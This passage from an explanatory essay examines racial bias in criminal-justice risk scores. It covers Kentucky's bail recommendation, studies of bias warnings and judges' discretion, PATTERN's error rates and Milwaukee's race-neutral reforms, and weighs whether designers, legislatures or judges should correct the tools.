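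The recommendation increased release without money bail by about half. Before the law, the rate was about 30% for both white and Black defendants. It rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the increase was larger for white defendants even among people with identical scores.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Those in counties with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to it, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Individual judges may therefore have treated Black and white defendants similarly, even though treatment differed by race across the state.

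Albright suggests that the recommendation worked because it protected judges from blame. If someone released without money bail committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them similar protection. That may explain why sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after the state introduced a sex offender tool, even though officially the tool could only lengthen them.

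A judge who treats a score of eight as a six has no such protection, because the record still shows the eight. Albright mentions the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed six people. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

Newer research on bail suggests that scores change decisions less than supporters or critics expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases and had results published in 2023 and 2025. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the tool, and this held across race and sex.

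Another 2025 bail study, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined 62 judges who often overrode a tool, some of whom did better than its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. A judge's discretion can improve on a score when the judge knows something useful about the case, and a general warning about a racial group does not provide that knowledge.

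Scores can also narrow racial gaps. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to an algorithm's risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The staff were not judges, but the result suggests that Kentucky's experience may not be typical.

### Whether a warning about bias changes decisions

None of these studies tested whether a caution like Wisconsin's changes a sentence, and no such experiment with sitting judges appears to exist. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the *Loomis* cautions on lay people in 2021. The cautions changed participants' risk estimates but not their bail decisions.

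Researchers in two other experiments gave lay participants more detail about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in cases built from COMPAS records. Each participant decided eight cases alone, 16 with a computer's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the computer's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the charts and arranged the recommendations to be right half the time for every group.

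They then measured the gap between each participant's false positive rates for Black and white candidates. It averaged 40 points for unaided decisions, 20 with balanced recommendations, and 17 with balanced recommendations and charts, so the charts narrowed the gap by at most three more points.

Even the larger drop may not be real. The measure counts a gap in either direction, and chance produces bigger gaps when people decide fewer cases. Someone who tossed a coin for every decision would have an average gap of about 38 points over eight cases, 27 over 16 and 20 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged this effect non-significant, but their results are very similar to those expected from coin tosses.

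Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied loan decisions. They built a model biased against women, either directly through gender or indirectly through attendance at a women's college. Telling participants that the model was biased did not by itself significantly change their decisions. When the bias came through the college and participants also saw an explanation of how each input affected the prediction, the disclosure led them to make more favourable decisions about the disadvantaged group. Explanations without the disclosure made participants more likely to follow the biased predictions.

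If judges respond in a similar way, a useful warning would identify the input that causes the error. A judge who reads that drug arrests inflate a score can check the file for them, but the Wisconsin caution doesn't give judges anything specific to check.

### What discounts would look like without guidance

The studies of judges give little reason to expect that judges would choose accurate discounts on their own. Few are likely to know even the rough Harris County estimate of label bias.

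Discounts would also vary from courtroom to courtroom. Suppose a tool overstates a group's scores by one point. If half of a county's judges subtract two points and the other half subtract nothing, the average correction is right, but the score of every defendant in the group is still wrong by a point. Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same written recommendation, and they would probably differ more if the law gave them no recommendation.

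Judges would not necessarily use their discretion in favour of Black defendants. In Virginia, the high scorers who received leniency were somewhat more likely to be white. Those judges had no written warning about the scores. A warning might have changed the pattern, but nobody has shown that it would. Some judges also give scores so little weight that lowering a score would barely affect the sentence.

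### What a designer can measure

Someone with thousands of scores and the later records of the people scored can estimate errors that a judge cannot see. The US Justice Department does this for PATTERN, the federal prison tool created under the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners it rates low risk can qualify for early release. Purves and Davis's *Criminal justice algorithms*, published in Route Fifty, describes the errors that the department reported in December 2021, relative to predictions for white prisoners.

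| Group | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2–3% too high | 4–5% too low |
| Black women | 6–7% too high | 1–2% too low |
| Native American men | 12–15% too low | 2% too low |

PATTERN also overpredicted general reoffending by 2–6% for Hispanic prisoners and 7–8% for Asian men.

Someone who knew only that PATTERN treats minorities unevenly would probably lower all of these scores. That would make a Black man's general score more accurate but his violence score less accurate, and it would make both scores less accurate for Native American men. But the review compares predictions with recorded reoffending, so it cannot detect label bias.

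Purves and Davis recommend considering a version of PATTERN that uses race, as separate tracks do. They think this could help Black prisoners without hurting white ones, because there is no cap on how many people can be released early. They acknowledge that it raises legal problems and could leave some prisoners worse off.

The figures in the review make that last concern serious. If the new version were more accurate, it would tend to raise Native American men's scores and Black men's violence scores, which could prevent some of them from getting early release. Congress might accept this for the sake of accuracy, but it would be an odd result for a reform meant to help minority prisoners.

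Designers can test changes like this, including the debiasing methods that Skeem and Lowenkamp compared, on old records before anyone's release depends on them. But designers do not know why police stopped a particular defendant. A private company may also keep its formula secret and have a commercial reason to defend it. Designers also have no special authority to decide how much accuracy the public should give up for more equal error rates.

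### Milwaukee and the limits of race-neutral fixes

Milwaukee County tried for years to reduce racial disparities, mostly at the bail stage, without using race. In 2005, the district attorney's office let the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, study its files. Meyn recounts that prosecutors were declining to charge 41% of white people arrested for possessing drug paraphernalia, compared with 27% of Black people.

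The county revised its bail tool in 2011, hoping that a formula would be less biased than decisions based on experience and local custom. The revised tool considered employment and how long a defendant had lived at one address. In 2015, the county replaced it with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses only the defendant's age, current charge and court history. The same year, prosecutors stopped charging people for drug paraphernalia.

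Police practices worked against these changes. In 2015, police made about 196,000 traffic and pedestrian stops in a city of about 600,000 people. Experts in a lawsuit found that police stopped Black people at six times the rate of white people, even after accounting for crime rates. The city agreed in 2018 to end baseless stops and racial profiling, but the independent monitor later found progress slow and uneven.

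Meyn concludes that Milwaukee has few race-neutral options left, and proposes the racial disparity cap partly for that reason. The city's history does not quite prove that so few options remain. Disparities persisted, but Meyn cites no study showing how large they would have been without the new tools, and the city was still changing its policing.

Milwaukee illustrates that removing inputs such as employment cannot correct a criminal record that police and prosecutors have already distorted. Similarly, a race-based discount could lower a defendant's score after a discriminatory stop, but the police would still make such stops.

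### What a legislature can decide

Someone has to choose how much risk a court should accept, because that choice can't be made from a risk score alone. Before Kentucky's 2011 law, judges released about 32% of defendants without requiring money. The law recommended this kind of release for everyone rated low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. Albright points out that the state could have set a much stricter cutoff using the same scores. The legislature made the choice publicly, and voters could hold its members responsible for the results.

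A legislature can also pay for testing on local defendants, order that an unreliable input be removed from everyone's score, and require the designer to publish error rates for each group and offence. In the United States, though, a race-based discount would still face strict scrutiny even if the legislature approved it.

Judges still have to apply whatever the legislature adopts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Stevenson and Doleac's warning that making scores less biased does not necessarily make their use less biased. Kentucky's recommendation was the same for every eligible defendant, and judges could override it just by telling a court officer something like "flight risk". A legislature that wants a correction to be applied evenly to defendants would have to track judges' decisions as well as the scores.

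It therefore makes sense for designers to correct errors in the formula and for legislatures to choose the cut points and inputs. Judges are better placed to correct what is specific to a defendant, such as a doubtful arrest. But in a state where neither the designer nor the legislature has measured the error, the judge will have a score that may be wrong and no good way to correct it.

### Changing what follows from a high score

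Sandra Mayson is sceptical of the usual technical fixes and would instead change how courts respond to risk. A high score could lead to support rather than detention. Meyn reports that Mayson would also use gaps in false positive rates to identify where disadvantaged communities need more resources.

In bail decisions, for example, if a score shows that a defendant is likely to miss a court date, the court can detain them or help them attend. In a New York study that Meyn cites, text-message reminders reduced missed court appearances by 26%. If the court sends reminders and the score was too high, the defendant gets a few unnecessary messages instead of weeks in jail. Such errors still waste some money, but how they are distributed between racial groups matters much less.

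Sentencing is harder because the defendant has committed a crime, and the judge may have reasons for prison unrelated to risk. Support may also fail to protect the public from someone likely to commit serious violence. The proposal is better suited to cases like those covered by Virginia's nonviolent tool, where the choice is between a short jail term and a sentence in the community. Even there, a high score could lead to so much compulsory treatment and supervision that the defendant ends up in jail for breaking the conditions.

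### Abandoning the tools

Some critics think courts should stop using risk scores. The Prison Policy Initiative and others argue that the tools can worsen racial disparities and justify more incarceration. The Virginia results give this argument some support. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, and the racial gap in sentences grew among the judges it influenced most. If courts abandoned the tool, it would also no longer be necessary to decide how much to discount each group's scores.

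The usual reply is that the alternative to a biased tool may be a more biased judge. According to Brookings, the important question is whether scores increase or reduce racial disparities compared with judges' own decisions, ideally tested by a randomised experiment. The bail trial published in 2023 and 2025 was roughly such an experiment, and it found no significant difference in errors for any race. This result does not show that the tool made decisions more discriminatory or that it was useful.

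Supporters can also point to what scores might achieve if judges relied on them more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm made bail decisions in place of judges. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. The real judges had released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. But in practice judges keep the final decision and often override the tool, so a court is unlikely to see gains that large.

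Purves and Davis oppose abandoning PATTERN because they think its errors may be fixable. Abandoning it would also remove a route to early release for federal prisoners with low ratings. Congress could base eligibility on the offence or on conduct in prison instead, but it would have to check whether those rules treated racial groups any more evenly. In a state like Virginia, where judges had largely stopped responding to their risk tool, giving it up would probably change little for defendants of any race.
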